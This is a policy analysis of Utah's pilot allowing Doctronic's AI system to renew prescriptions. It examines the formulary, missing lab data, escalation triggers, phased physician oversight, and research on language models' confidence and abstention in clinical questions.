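# Oversight of AI systems that renew prescriptions on their own authority

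## How prescription renewal works and what Utah delegated to an AI system

A prescription renewal is a new authorization to keep supplying a medicine that a patient already takes. In the United States, state and federal laws reserve that decision for licensed professionals, usually physicians. Utah is testing an exception under a contract it signed in October 2025 with Doctronic, a company that runs an online AI health service. The contract allows Doctronic's AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The system interviews the patient, checks which medicines pharmacies have supplied before, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in January 2026 in a press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, which described the pilot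 as the country's first state-approved program of its kind.

Most renewals are routine, such as another 90 days of the same tablet for a patient whose cholesterol is under control. A few are dangerous but can look just as routine. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can seriously harm someone who has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The main test of oversight is whether someone notices such a patient in time.

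### Renewals without AI

A prescription usually allows a set number of refills, which the pharmacy can dispense under the original authorization. When those run out, the patient needs a new prescription, which *Out of medication refills?*, a patient guide from the mail-order pharmacy Express Scripts, calls a renewal. News reports and Doctronic's own web pages often use "refill" for both.

Patients often find out at the pharmacy counter. The pharmacist contacts the prescriber's office and everybody waits, for 24 to 72 hours according to Doctronic's *Pharmacy Staff Scripts*, a set of lines that the company wrote for Utah pharmacy staff to use with customers. (That figure comes from the firm selling the faster option.)

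In the office, the request joins a queue. A covering clinician, who stands in for the patient's own doctor and may never have met the patient, may handle it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes covering clinicians approving requests with little individual review of recent blood tests, blood pressure or changes in health. The Office supervises the pilot, which looks better if ordinary practice is poor. The evidence for the description is also thin, consisting of a pharmacy trade magazine article about medical records that do not connect. The Office admits that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each renewal are limited. It is therefore hard to judge the quality of the human decisions that the AI system would replace.

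Many clinics have a nurse or clinic pharmacist handle routine renewal requests under a written protocol signed by a physician. The protocol lists medicines and the conditions for renewing them, such as a visit within the past year or a recent kidney test for a drug that the kidneys clear. The nurse or pharmacist compares each request with the protocol, issues the renewal under the physician's authority if it meets the conditions, and sends the rest to the physician. Clinics therefore already delegate renewals to people who follow rules, but a nurse holds a license, can usually open the patient's chart, and can stop when something comes up that the protocol doesn't mention.

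Most states also let pharmacists supply a long-term medicine without a new authorization when they cannot reach the prescriber, unless the medicine is a controlled substance (a drug, such as an opioid, that the law restricts because people may abuse it). According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Utah's rule covers a medicine that the patient currently uses and that the pharmacy has on file. The pharmacist may dispense 30 days' worth or the quantity last supplied. The patient still needs a renewal after this emergency supply.

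Doctronic's script for pharmacy staff omits the stopgap supply allowed under Utah's emergency rule. If a customer asks why the pharmacist can't supply more, the suggested reply is that "by law" staff can dispense only on an active prescription with refills available, which is not quite true under that rule.

Doctors and Doctronic disagree about whether renewing a prescription is administrative or clinical work. The company's proposal to the state, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, places refills among "repetitive administrative tasks". The American Medical Association has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", and Smith told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history has changed. Doctronic partly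 concedes the point, since it designed its interview to mirror a physician's clinical reasoning, which a purely administrative task wouldn't need. Both sides can be right about the typical case, because most renewals change nothing, but determining which ones is clinical work.

### Who takes part

Doctronic, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract on October 23 and 24, 2025. (The published copy is signed but still has "draft" in its heading.) Chief executive Matt Pavelle, who founded Doctronic with the physician Adam Oskowitz, signed for the company. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period.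 It does this through a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Division of Professional Licensing, which oversees clinicians' licenses, agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic's AI renewals. The agreement runs for twelve months, and the company may ask for one extension of up to twelve more.

Doctronic's physicians did not sign, but they do much of the oversight. They review the AI system's decisions and take the cases it hands over, and they work for the company whose product they are checking. Pharmacists receive the renewals and can send a doubtful one back to a Doctronic physician. Patients must consent to the program and can ask for a human decision at any point.

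The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had no part in signing the agreement and complained in a letter of April 20, 2026 that it had learned of it only afterwards. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), officials said that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role is advisory, and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

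The pilot's launch is usually dated to January 2026 because the state announced it on January 6. The first renewals came in December 2025, according to a commerce department spokeswoman in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahns can use A.I. to renew their drug prescriptions* (2026).

### One patient's request

Suppose a woman in a rural Utah county has no refills left on her lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet on Doctronic's list. Someone at the pharmacy shows her a QR code that opens the service on her phone. The contract sets out most of the steps that follow.

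She creates a free account. Before the system continues, it must disclose that she is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use her data and how she can complain to the state, and she must acknowledge this. Software confirms that she is in Utah. An outside company then verifies her identity to a federal standard for remote identity checks. She does this by uploading an ID and a selfie, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

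Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. Image recognition software reads the medicine and dose and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If the software can't read the label or the names don't match, the process stops and she gets an email address for technical support instead of a physician. Doctronic's public descriptions of the steps don't mention the photograph, so the company may have changed this step since the signing.

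The system then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the medicines dispensed to patients. Oskowitz told The Salt Lake Tribune that the database connects to about 95% of pharmacies. The query should confirm the prescription and detect any newer one. If her doctor halved the dose last month and she photographed the old bottle, the mismatch sends her case to a physician licensed in Utah.

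Now comes the interview, which has eight parts:

1. the medicine itself, with its dose, frequency and route
2. the condition it treats
3. whether it is working
4. side effects
5. other medicines and supplements that might interact with it
6. recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests she should have had
7. allergies
8. symptoms connected with the medicine or the condition

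According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the system interviews the patient and also uses First Data Bank, a commercial drug database, to screen for interactions, allergies and other reasons not to use the drug. Much still depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to tell. Michelle McOmber, who runs the Utah Medical Association, raised the case of patients who do not know all the drugs they take. She also asked how the system would know that a doctor had meant a prescription as a temporary trial. A dispensing record looks the same for a trial as for a long-term prescription.

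The system compares all this with clinical guidelines and decides whether to renew. It can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days of the medicine she already takes, but it cannot start a new medicine or alter her treatment. If her case falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or raises a safety concern, it goes to a physician. The system may eventually approve renewals on its own, but a patient who doesn't get approval can still take the request to a doctor.

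An approved renewal is sent electronically to the Utah pharmacy the patient has chosen, with a label identifying it as AI-generated. During the pilot's opening phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it is sent. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or by video, before the system can renew that medicine again.

The service launched at $4 per renewal, not including the medicine. By late July 2026, one company page described renewals as "currently free", but Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait* still listed the $4 fee. A video visit with a Doctronic physician costs $39.

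### Four degrees of delegation

Much of the publicity for the pilot calls the system "autonomous", a term too broad to specify how much authority the system has. A clinic or a state can give an AI system four distinct levels of authority over a renewal, which differ mainly in when a clinician looks at the case. The errors that matter most here are false approvals, which are renewals that the system grants but that a careful clinician with full information would have refused or changed.

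| Degree | What the AI system does | When a clinician looks | How a false approval reaches the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends | While making the decision | The clinician follows bad advice |
| Approval | Decides, then waits | Before the prescription goes out | The clinician signs off on the error |
| Action with full later review | Decides and sends | Afterwards, in every case | At once, though a reviewer may catch it later |
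| Action with sampled review | Decides and sends | Afterwards, in a fraction of cases | At once, and usually nobody reviews it |

Most clinical decision support gives advice. The software flags an interaction or suggests a dose, and the clinician decides what to do. Under approval, the software has already reached a decision, and the clinician's job is to object if it is wrong. The clinician formally controls the outcome in both cases, but agreeing with a finished answer takes less work than producing one, and a tired reviewer can do it very quickly.

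The larger change comes when the system issues prescriptions before a person reviews them. A reviewer who reads the case afterward can phone the pharmacy or the patient, but the patient may have already taken the first tablets, so the value of the review depends on how soon it happens. If only a sample of cases is reviewed, most are never checked. A sample can show roughly how often the system makes mistakes, but it will rarely protect a particular patient from one.

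Utah's contract skips advice and moves through the other three degrees in order, as three phases. Under the contract, the state has delegated the power to issue renewals, but for at least the first seven months the AI system prepared decisions and physicians released them. "Right now it's still humans in the loop, doctors in the loop," Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, adding that the AI was "still doing all the work". In July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

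Doctronic gives patients inconsistent information about a doctor's role in renewals. On its program page, as updated on July 23, 2026, the company says a physician "does not need to approve each individual renewal". On the portal where patients request renewals, it promises that a doctor will review their medications. Only the portal's version matches the state's account of the opening phase.

### What delegation is supposed to gain

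The argument for letting an AI system renew prescriptions begins with missed doses. Medical Economics (2026) published a simple version, in which someone runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks, skips doses, and runs a higher risk of a stroke or heart attack. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites a 2014 review by Iuga and McGuire for estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending a year in the United States.

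Those figures cover every reason for not taking a medicine, including side effects and forgetting. Faster renewal helps only the people who stopped because their authorization ran out. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, without naming a study, that about 30% of the problem comes from "friction in the system", but his examples of friction included not being able to afford the medicine, which faster renewal would not fix. The Utah Department of Commerce said, also without a source, that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, but that figure measures workload rather than how many patients go without their medicine.

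A patient facing three weeks without pills may already be able to get a 30-day emergency supply from a pharmacist in Utah. If pharmacists use this power freely, the AI system would mostly save patients a phone call and some worry, but the gain could be real if they seldom use it. The case for the pilot depends a great deal on how often pharmacists provide these supplies, and none of the pilot's documents gives a figure.

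Clinician shortages are the other main argument, and the evidence of need is better here. Doctronic's proposal cites reporting that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Preliminary figures from Utah's Office of Professional Licensure Review (OPLR) show that the number of full-time-equivalent primary care physicians per 10,000 people fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, while the ratio for all physicians rose by 7%. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, also lists provider shortages and cost among the obstacles that the pilot addresses.

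But a shortage of doctors doesn't show that this remedy saves doctors' time. As long as a Doctronic physician reads every case, the work has moved from the patient's own clinic to the company, and there may be no less of it. Physicians save substantial time only when they stop reading most of the renewals. That saving is the main benefit to clinicians, and getting all of it requires accepting the least oversight in the plan.

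The Office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. These patients have the most to gain from AI renewal, because they may have no office to call and a renewal in minutes could prevent a gap in treatment. But they are also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice that the medicine no longer suits them.

About three months after the launch, Utah officials acknowledged that they did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits", in a status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. They had only anecdotal reports that the service was available in several languages and at all hours, answered quickly, sometimes collected a fuller medical history than usual, and was convenient for some pharmacists. The Office's May 6 memorandum still called the benefits "prospective". The state later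 released five-month results, summarized in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which report how often physicians agreed with the system but not whether patients missed fewer doses.

Pavelle says repeat use is "off the charts", which suggests that people like the service. Repeat use is weak evidence about adherence, though, because people who go online to renew a prescription are probably already trying to keep taking it. The Office recognizes this as an unknown self-selection bias. A fair test would use dispensing records to compare gaps in supply between Doctronic's users and similar patients who renewed the ordinary way. The state has said it will track adherence, cost and access, but has scheduled most of those measures for the later phases. Utah could therefore let the system start issuing renewals without prior approval before it knows whether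 faster renewals have helped patients stay on their medicine.

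## Which medicines the system may renew and what it can see

Before the AI system considers a patient's answers, the formulary determines whether it may renew her medicine, and the system's data sources limit what it can know about her. Utah officials defend the gaps in the data partly on the grounds that the formulary excludes the riskiest medicines.

### What is on the list

The formulary in the signed agreement has 192 entries. Doctronic's public version, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, had 190 in June 2026. It lacks a lidocaine patch and a headache pill containing butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming. Fierce Healthcare reported 191 entries.

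Fourteen entries on the list are vitamins or supplements, and anyone can buy several others, such as ibuprofen and the allergy tablet loratadine, without a prescription. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, considers most of the medicines low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She also warned of scope creep. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic removed all injectables from the list for safety but hopes to add medicines once the system has proved safe. He mentioned GLP-1s, a class of mostly injected drugs for diabetes and obesity.

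The system may renew only medicines on the list. This limit and the bans on new medicines and treatment changes rule out some frightening errors, such as putting a patient on the wrong drug or multiplying her dose by ten. The system could still continue a treatment that should have changed. Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight* (2026) lists the usual reasons for a change: worse kidney function, a new drug, side effects, or progression of the disease. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warned in its April letter that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

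Official and company descriptions of what the list leaves out differ. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) gave four exclusions in its May memorandum: controlled substances, injectables, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, and short courses of antibiotics. Doctronic mentions controlled substances, ADHD medicines and injectables. The agreement excludes only controlled substances by name. In practice, the list determines what the system may renew.

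The list of medicines does not fully match the descriptions of it. Officials assured the medical board in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026) that the system renews only prescriptions for specific chronic conditions, yet the signed list includes a cough and cold syrup. Doctronic's page excludes injectables but gives Depo-Provera, an injected contraceptive, as a brand name for one of its entries. This may just be a careless choice of brand name, since the same drug also comes as a tablet. Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists reviewed the list before launch, and Doctronic dropped several riskier medicines on their advice.

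A list of permitted medicines is useful because software can enforce it without clinical judgment. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely, and that fixed blocks in the software prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. Those blocks don't protect a patient whose medicine is on the list but no longer suits her.

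### Medicines that need blood tests

Of the four exclusions, the one for drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring matters most to the state's case, but it is hard to reconcile with the signed list. That list includes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, the blood thinner apixaban, the diuretic furosemide, and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. When signed, it also included flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

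The reviewers did leave out some obvious candidates: warfarin, lithium and methotrexate, which all require frequent blood tests. Perhaps that is what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy meant by "routine". In late October, its *Frequently Asked Questions* described the excluded group more narrowly, as "higher-risk categories needing continuous monitoring", which fits the list better.

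Levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan both need blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out. Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that the thyroid no longer makes in sufficient quantity, and the right dose can change over time. Pregnancy raises the need for it, and estrogen tablets can too. Iron or calcium tablets reduce how much of it the gut absorbs. The usual test measures thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases to stimulate the thyroid. A high reading generally means the dose is too low, and a low reading generally means it is too high. Doctors typically repeat the test about once a year in a stable patient.

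Symptoms are a poor substitute for that test. Too little hormone causes tiredness and weight gain, but so do many other things. An older patient taking slightly too much may feel well while her bones thin and her risk rises of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A good interview could pick up the pregnancy or the iron tablets, but it would probably miss a gradual change in hormone level.

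Sacubitril-valsartan relaxes the blood vessels and eases the load on a failing heart. It can also reduce kidney function and raise blood potassium, and patients often feel neither until the problem is serious. Very high potassium can stop the heart. Dehydration from a stomach bug or a few weeks of ibuprofen can be enough to trigger these problems. Spironolactone, which many heart failure patients also take, raises potassium further. A single blood test would detect both problems by measuring potassium and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. Doctronic's formulary includes all three drugs.

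The memorandum contains further evidence that the exclusion is incomplete. To illustrate the value of laboratory results, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited creatinine for patients on metformin, liver enzymes for those on statins, and hemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar) for adjusting diabetes treatment. Metformin, five statins and several other diabetes drugs are on the list. Yet the Office also wrote that the formulary had "already excluded the medications for which a comprehensive EHR would matter most". That is defensible if "most" means drugs like warfarin and lithium, but the list still includes many medicines for which the health record matters a good deal.

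### What the two kinds of record contain

The system relies on the patient's answers, her photograph of the label, and the dispensing record from Surescripts. It doesn't need her electronic health record (EHR), which her clinic keeps. The Office compared the dispensing record with the EHR in its memorandum, and the differences are large.

| What a clinician might want to know | Dispensing record | EHR |
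|---|---|---|
| Medicines supplied, with doses and dates | Yes | Shows what clinicians prescribed, not always what the patient collected |
| Blood test results and trends | No | Yes, if someone ordered the tests |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | No | Yes, from past visits |
| New diagnoses or a pregnancy | No, though a new drug can be a clue | Usually |
| Allergies and bad reactions | At most a hint, when supplies stop | Yes, including a reaction to a single dose |
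| Why a doctor stopped or changed a medicine | No | Often, in visit notes or a hospital discharge summary |

The dispensing record can show when another doctor has changed a patient's medicine. Suppose a cardiologist switches a patient from lisinopril to sacubitril-valsartan, and the patient later asks Doctronic to renew the lisinopril because she still has the old bottle. Taking both drugs can cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat. The dispensing record should reveal the new drug, and the interaction check should then stop the renewal. A clinic's own file might miss the switch if the cardiologist works for a different hospital system.

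But the dispensing record can't show that her potassium has been climbing since the switch, so the system has only the interview to find that out. The agreement mentions laboratory tests of patients only once, in an interview question that asks whether she has had them. She can truthfully answer yes even if she doesn't know the result or is thinking of a test from two years ago. The same problem arises with blood pressure. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas the pharmacist can.

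In the crossover study *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, junior pharmacists checked 213 prescriptions with and without help from an AI system. The system had no information on past medicines, allergies, or kidney and liver function, and the researchers acknowledged that some dosing decisions can't be fully settled without laboratory values. Doctronic's system does obtain a medication history and ask about allergies, but nothing in its published workflow supplies laboratory values.

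An EHR can also be incomplete, since it contains a TSH result only if somebody ordered the test. But a clinician who finds no thyroid test in the chart for the past three years still learns that the patient needs one.

### The state's decision to make health records optional

Critics of the pilot wanted Utah to require a connection to patients' health records, and the state responded in its May memorandum. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that a full record would, in principle, support a much better informed decision, but argued that ordinary renewals also rely on limited information. By 2021, about 96% of American acute care hospitals outside the federal system and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic health record software, but those systems often don't exchange records. Emergency doctors may have only a dispensing record and the patient's word.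 Telehealth companies renew long-term medicines for people whose earlier records they typically can't obtain, and pharmacists base emergency supplies on dispensing history alone. Requiring records from Doctronic would hold the AI system to a standard that several existing ways of renewing prescriptions don't meet.

This comparison is too favorable to the pilot. A pharmacist's emergency supply is a stopgap, while Doctronic's renewal is a full new authorization. A covering clinician who approves a queue of requests without opening the charts could still open one if something looked odd. Doctronic's system does not have the chart, which is harder to fix than a clinician's failure to read it.

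The Office itself acknowledged part of this argument. Emergency doctors can examine the patient and take her blood pressure, and a local pharmacist may know her. Treating a chronic disease depends instead on what has changed since the last decision, such as kidney function, blood pressure or mood. Officials wrote that neither one Surescripts query nor one AI conversation "reliably captures" such changes. They concluded that missing information generally matters most in chronic care, which is what the pilot covers.

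The Office then set out three options. Under Option A, the system could renew a prescription only if Doctronic retrieved the patient's EHR through a recognized record-sharing network or the patient agreed, on her first or second visit, to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician. After the appointment, Doctronic would keep its own record. Under Option B, Doctronic must recommend record sharing or the appointment at the same point. The patient may decline both and still get her renewal, but Doctronic must record her reason, such as privacy or having no previous doctor. Option C would have left the pilot unchanged.

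The Office chose Option B. It judged that Option A would add little safety, because the formulary already left out the most sensitive medicines and physicians were reviewing every renewal. It also judged that adults without a primary care provider would lose access under Option A. It considered the information available under Option B comparable to that in several ordinary channels, and it expected the pilot to produce valuable data, including on why patients refuse to share records.

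Relying on physician review is the weakest part of this reasoning, because the plan is for physicians to stop reviewing renewals before they go out. The access argument is also weaker than it looks. People without a doctor could have qualified under Option A by taking the free appointment, so Option A would have excluded only those who had no retrievable record and didn't take the appointment. That number is unknown, but Option B should reveal it, which is a decent reason to try that option first, at least while physicians still approve each renewal.

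Option A also had a gap, because a record that begins with one video call contains no blood results unless the clinician orders some. The patient would have had a record, but it might not have included the test they needed.

### Extra conditions for a few medicines

For some medicines the Office went further. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticized several entries on the formulary, and after consulting clinical experts the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed these changes:

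| Medicine | Proposed condition on renewal | Proposed physician visits |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs | Remove from the formulary | None |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask before every refill about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and recent or planned procedures; any "yes" goes to a physician. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Have current laboratory values on file | Around day 90, with a kidney function check, then a review twice a year |
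| Corticosteroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | No autonomous renewal of short courses with a tapering dose | For long-term prednisone, at day 60 and then every three months, covering blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Have a basic metabolic panel (a blood test of salts, sugar and kidney function) on file within 30 days of the first refill | At day 90, with blood salts and blood pressure |

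The requirement for laboratory values is hard to reconcile with the claim that the formulary excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. It could also make the soft requirement in Option B work much like a hard one for some patients. A patient on apixaban who declines both record sharing and the appointment may have no results on file, and the system couldn't release her renewal without them.

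The proposals are based on the complaints, not on a review of every medicine on the list. They cover chlorthalidone but leave out furosemide and torsemide, two other diuretics that can disturb blood salts. They include clopidogrel but not ticagrelor, which also raises the risk of bleeding. They set no special conditions for levothyroxine or sacubitril-valsartan.

The state has adopted at least one of the proposals. Flecainide was still on Doctronic's public list on June 10, but by late October the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that flecainide and butalbital had come off the formulary. The office was answering a question about changes to the contract, and it also covered new criteria for moving to the second phase. It didn't mention the health record condition or the rules for anticoagulants, steroids and chlorthalidone.

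The state appears to have done something about them. State of Utah slides prepared for a licensing board list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" and "clarification of process on certain drugs" among the pilot's enhancements, with no further detail. The agreement also requires Doctronic to follow any other safeguards that the Office prescribes, so a rule could be in force without a contract amendment. Neither the slides nor the list of contract changes shows whether Doctronic must have a kidney test on file before the system renews a patient's apixaban.

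### The problem of missing data

On August 31, 2026, Jaiswal and colleagues published a critique of the pilot, *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, in JAMA Internal Medicine. They noted that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

A rule might send any heart failure patient with a potassium level above 5.5 to a physician. If the system never receives a potassium level, the rule is not triggered, and the request looks the same as a healthy patient's. The pilot's rules also require the system to hand over cases with conflicting information, but a conflict requires two sources, and for blood results the system has at most one, the patient's memory.

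The closest Utah has come to a reply is the May memorandum, which predates the article by almost four months. In it, the state argued that the formulary had removed the medicines for which records matter most, so requiring access to records would add little for the rest. That argument holds for an allergy tablet but not for sacubitril-valsartan, and the Office concedes in its own proposals for apixaban and chlorthalidone that some medicines on the list need a blood test.

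The system may renew a medicine only a limited number of times before the patient sees a clinician. This helps a little, because the clinician can order tests at the visit. But the agreement doesn't specify the number for any medicine. It requires only that the limits follow the accepted standard of care, and a video visit without any blood test would count as a visit.

Physician review doesn't automatically fill the gap either, since a reviewer who reads only what the AI system collected is missing the same results. Some of Doctronic's reviewers evidently noticed that information was missing. Fierce Healthcare reported that when they withheld approval during the first five months, they did so by asking for more information.

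Jaiswal and colleagues are right about a rule that waits for an abnormal result, but a rule can also respond to a missing result, as the Office's proposal for apixaban would. Refusing the renewal could do more harm than the missing test, because stopping apixaban suddenly raises the risk of a clot, and a patient without levothyroxine will slowly become ill. It would often be safer to renew for 30 days, which the system can already do, and require a test before the next renewal. More patients would then need a laboratory visit and more cases would reach a physician, which would use up some of the time the pilot is meant to save. The Office has proposed requiring results on file for only four medicines: apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone.

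## When the system must hand a case to a clinician

Requiring a blood test before a renewal helps only if the request reaches someone who can order the test. In the pilot, this happens through escalation: the AI system passes the case to a human clinician to decide. As long as physicians approve every renewal in advance, they see every case, escalated or not. Once they stop, they will decide only the escalated cases before the prescription goes out, so it will matter much more that the system escalates the right ones.

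### Routes to a physician

The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic lets the system, the patient or the pharmacist send a case to a physician. It defines some triggers precisely but barely defines others.

| Trigger | What the agreement specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Newer prescription on record | A different dose or schedule in the Surescripts record sends the case to a Utah-licensed provider | Very little |
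| Conflicting information | The system escalates when it detects a conflict | Which conflicts count |
| Clinical complexity | The system escalates above "predetermined safety thresholds" | The thresholds and what they measure |
| Possible complication of the medicine | The system escalates when the patient's condition suggests one | Which symptoms or signs count |
| Case outside clinical guidelines | The system escalates | Which guidelines apply |
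| Patient's request | The patient can ask at any point, and the interface must show the option clearly throughout | How soon a physician responds |
| Pharmacist's concern | The pharmacist can refer any AI-generated renewal directly to Doctronic's physicians | How soon a physician responds |

The rule on newer prescriptions is the only automatic trigger in the table that an outsider could test properly. A tester could submit an outdated label and see whether the case reaches a physician. Nobody outside the company and perhaps the state could test the clinical complexity trigger this way, because they wouldn't know which result to expect. Healthesystems noted that Doctronic has not publicly detailed which clinical factors the system evaluates.

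Two later accounts add a little detail. According to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026), the system must escalate when a patient reports concerning symptoms, when it finds a possible drug interaction, or when "any other safety flag" comes up. TechTarget listed complications and the need for new laboratory work as reasons for actual escalations. Neither account makes clear whether the system would escalate the case of a patient who feels a bit more tired than usual.

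The vague triggers also have legal consequences. Utah's telehealth law requires providers to be able to make appropriate referrals for patients who need other care. Under the agreement, the AI system counts as meeting that duty if it follows the escalation protocols, so a company can comply by following thresholds that the public cannot see. The state may have seen more detail than it has published.

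Patients and pharmacists can catch some cases that the automatic triggers miss. Patients can ask for a human if they feel uneasy, but they usually feel fine while their potassium is rising. The pharmacist sees the case only after the renewal arrives, but may know that the patient has just bought ibuprofen at the same counter. From the second phase on, Doctronic must measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. A rise in pharmacists' requests would be a useful warning that the triggers miss too many cases, though the agreement does not set a rate at which anyone must act.

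Some requests never reach a clinician because the software refers patients to technical support when it can't match the name on the label to their verified identity. This is sensible protection against fraud, but it also stops a recently married woman whose bottle carries her old surname. She may need her tablets as urgently as someone with a complicated medical history.

ABC News reported that escalated patients go to a doctor who works for Doctronic's own telehealth service. It is less clear what they pay. Medical Economics reported in January that patients whom the system did not clear could get a free video visit, but by July Doctronic's program page listed only its usual price for video visits, with no exception for escalated patients. Under the agreement, urgent cases are to get immediate physician attention, but there is no deadline for the rest.

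### Fixed rules and the model's own doubt

Some automatic triggers are fixed rules, such as escalating a case if the recorded dose differs from the dose on the label. These rules always give the same result for the same facts. Other triggers depend on the AI model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The agreement includes both kinds without specifying which triggers are which.

Fixed rules are easier to test, and patients have a harder time persuading the system to ignore them. Doctronic's interaction and allergy screening can use fixed rules through the First Data Bank database. But even a fixed rule may depend on the language model for its input. If a patient types that she takes "something my sister gave me for my knee", the software has to turn this into the name of a drug before the database can check it. If it guesses wrong, the screening could miss a problem because it checked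 the wrong drug.

Fixed rules also miss whatever their designers did not think of. A patient might mention that she has been sleeping in a chair. This can be a sign of worsening heart failure, which makes it harder to breathe lying flat, but it is unlikely to be on a list of side effects. A capable language model could recognize the warning sign, which is the best argument for letting the model escalate cases on its own judgment.

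It is hard to know when that judgment is reliable. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described automated escalation "where clinical uncertainty is detected", and Doctronic uses similar words, but neither explains how the system measures uncertainty. A developer could ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. It could also run the same case several times and escalate if the answers differ, but this wouldn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Doctronic also proposes a second language model to review all patient interactions. That model may catch a careless inference, but it won't find a kidney problem that appears nowhere in the conversation.

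Research gives little reason to rely on a model's stated confidence alone when deciding which cases to escalate. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties and asked how confident they were in each answer. The weaker models tended to be more confident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%, while the much smaller Qwen2-7B answered 46% correctly with an average confidence of 76%. The bigger problem for escalation is that no model's average confidence differed by more than 5.4 percentage points between its right and wrong answers. A threshold based on stated confidence would therefore either escalate a large share of the correct answers or let most of the wrong ones through.

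Abstention, in which a model declines to answer when it lacks grounds to, is closer to what a renewal system has to do. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot et al., 2025) tested it by altering medical exam questions so that some no longer had a correct option, and by adding questions about an organ that does not exist. The models often gave confident answers anyway. Outside medicine, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested twenty models and found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average.

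In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions. Even accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain, but giving them an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or more elaborate prompts. This suggests that a renewal system should include "send to a physician" among the standard answers to every request, instead of relying on the model to abstain unprompted.

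These results are limited evidence about the pilot because none of the studies tested Doctronic's system, and many of the models they tested are old and much weaker than newer ones. Exam questions also differ from interviews, in which the system can ask follow-up questions. But even a better model would lack the patient's blood results, so it would have to treat a missing result as a reason for doubt.

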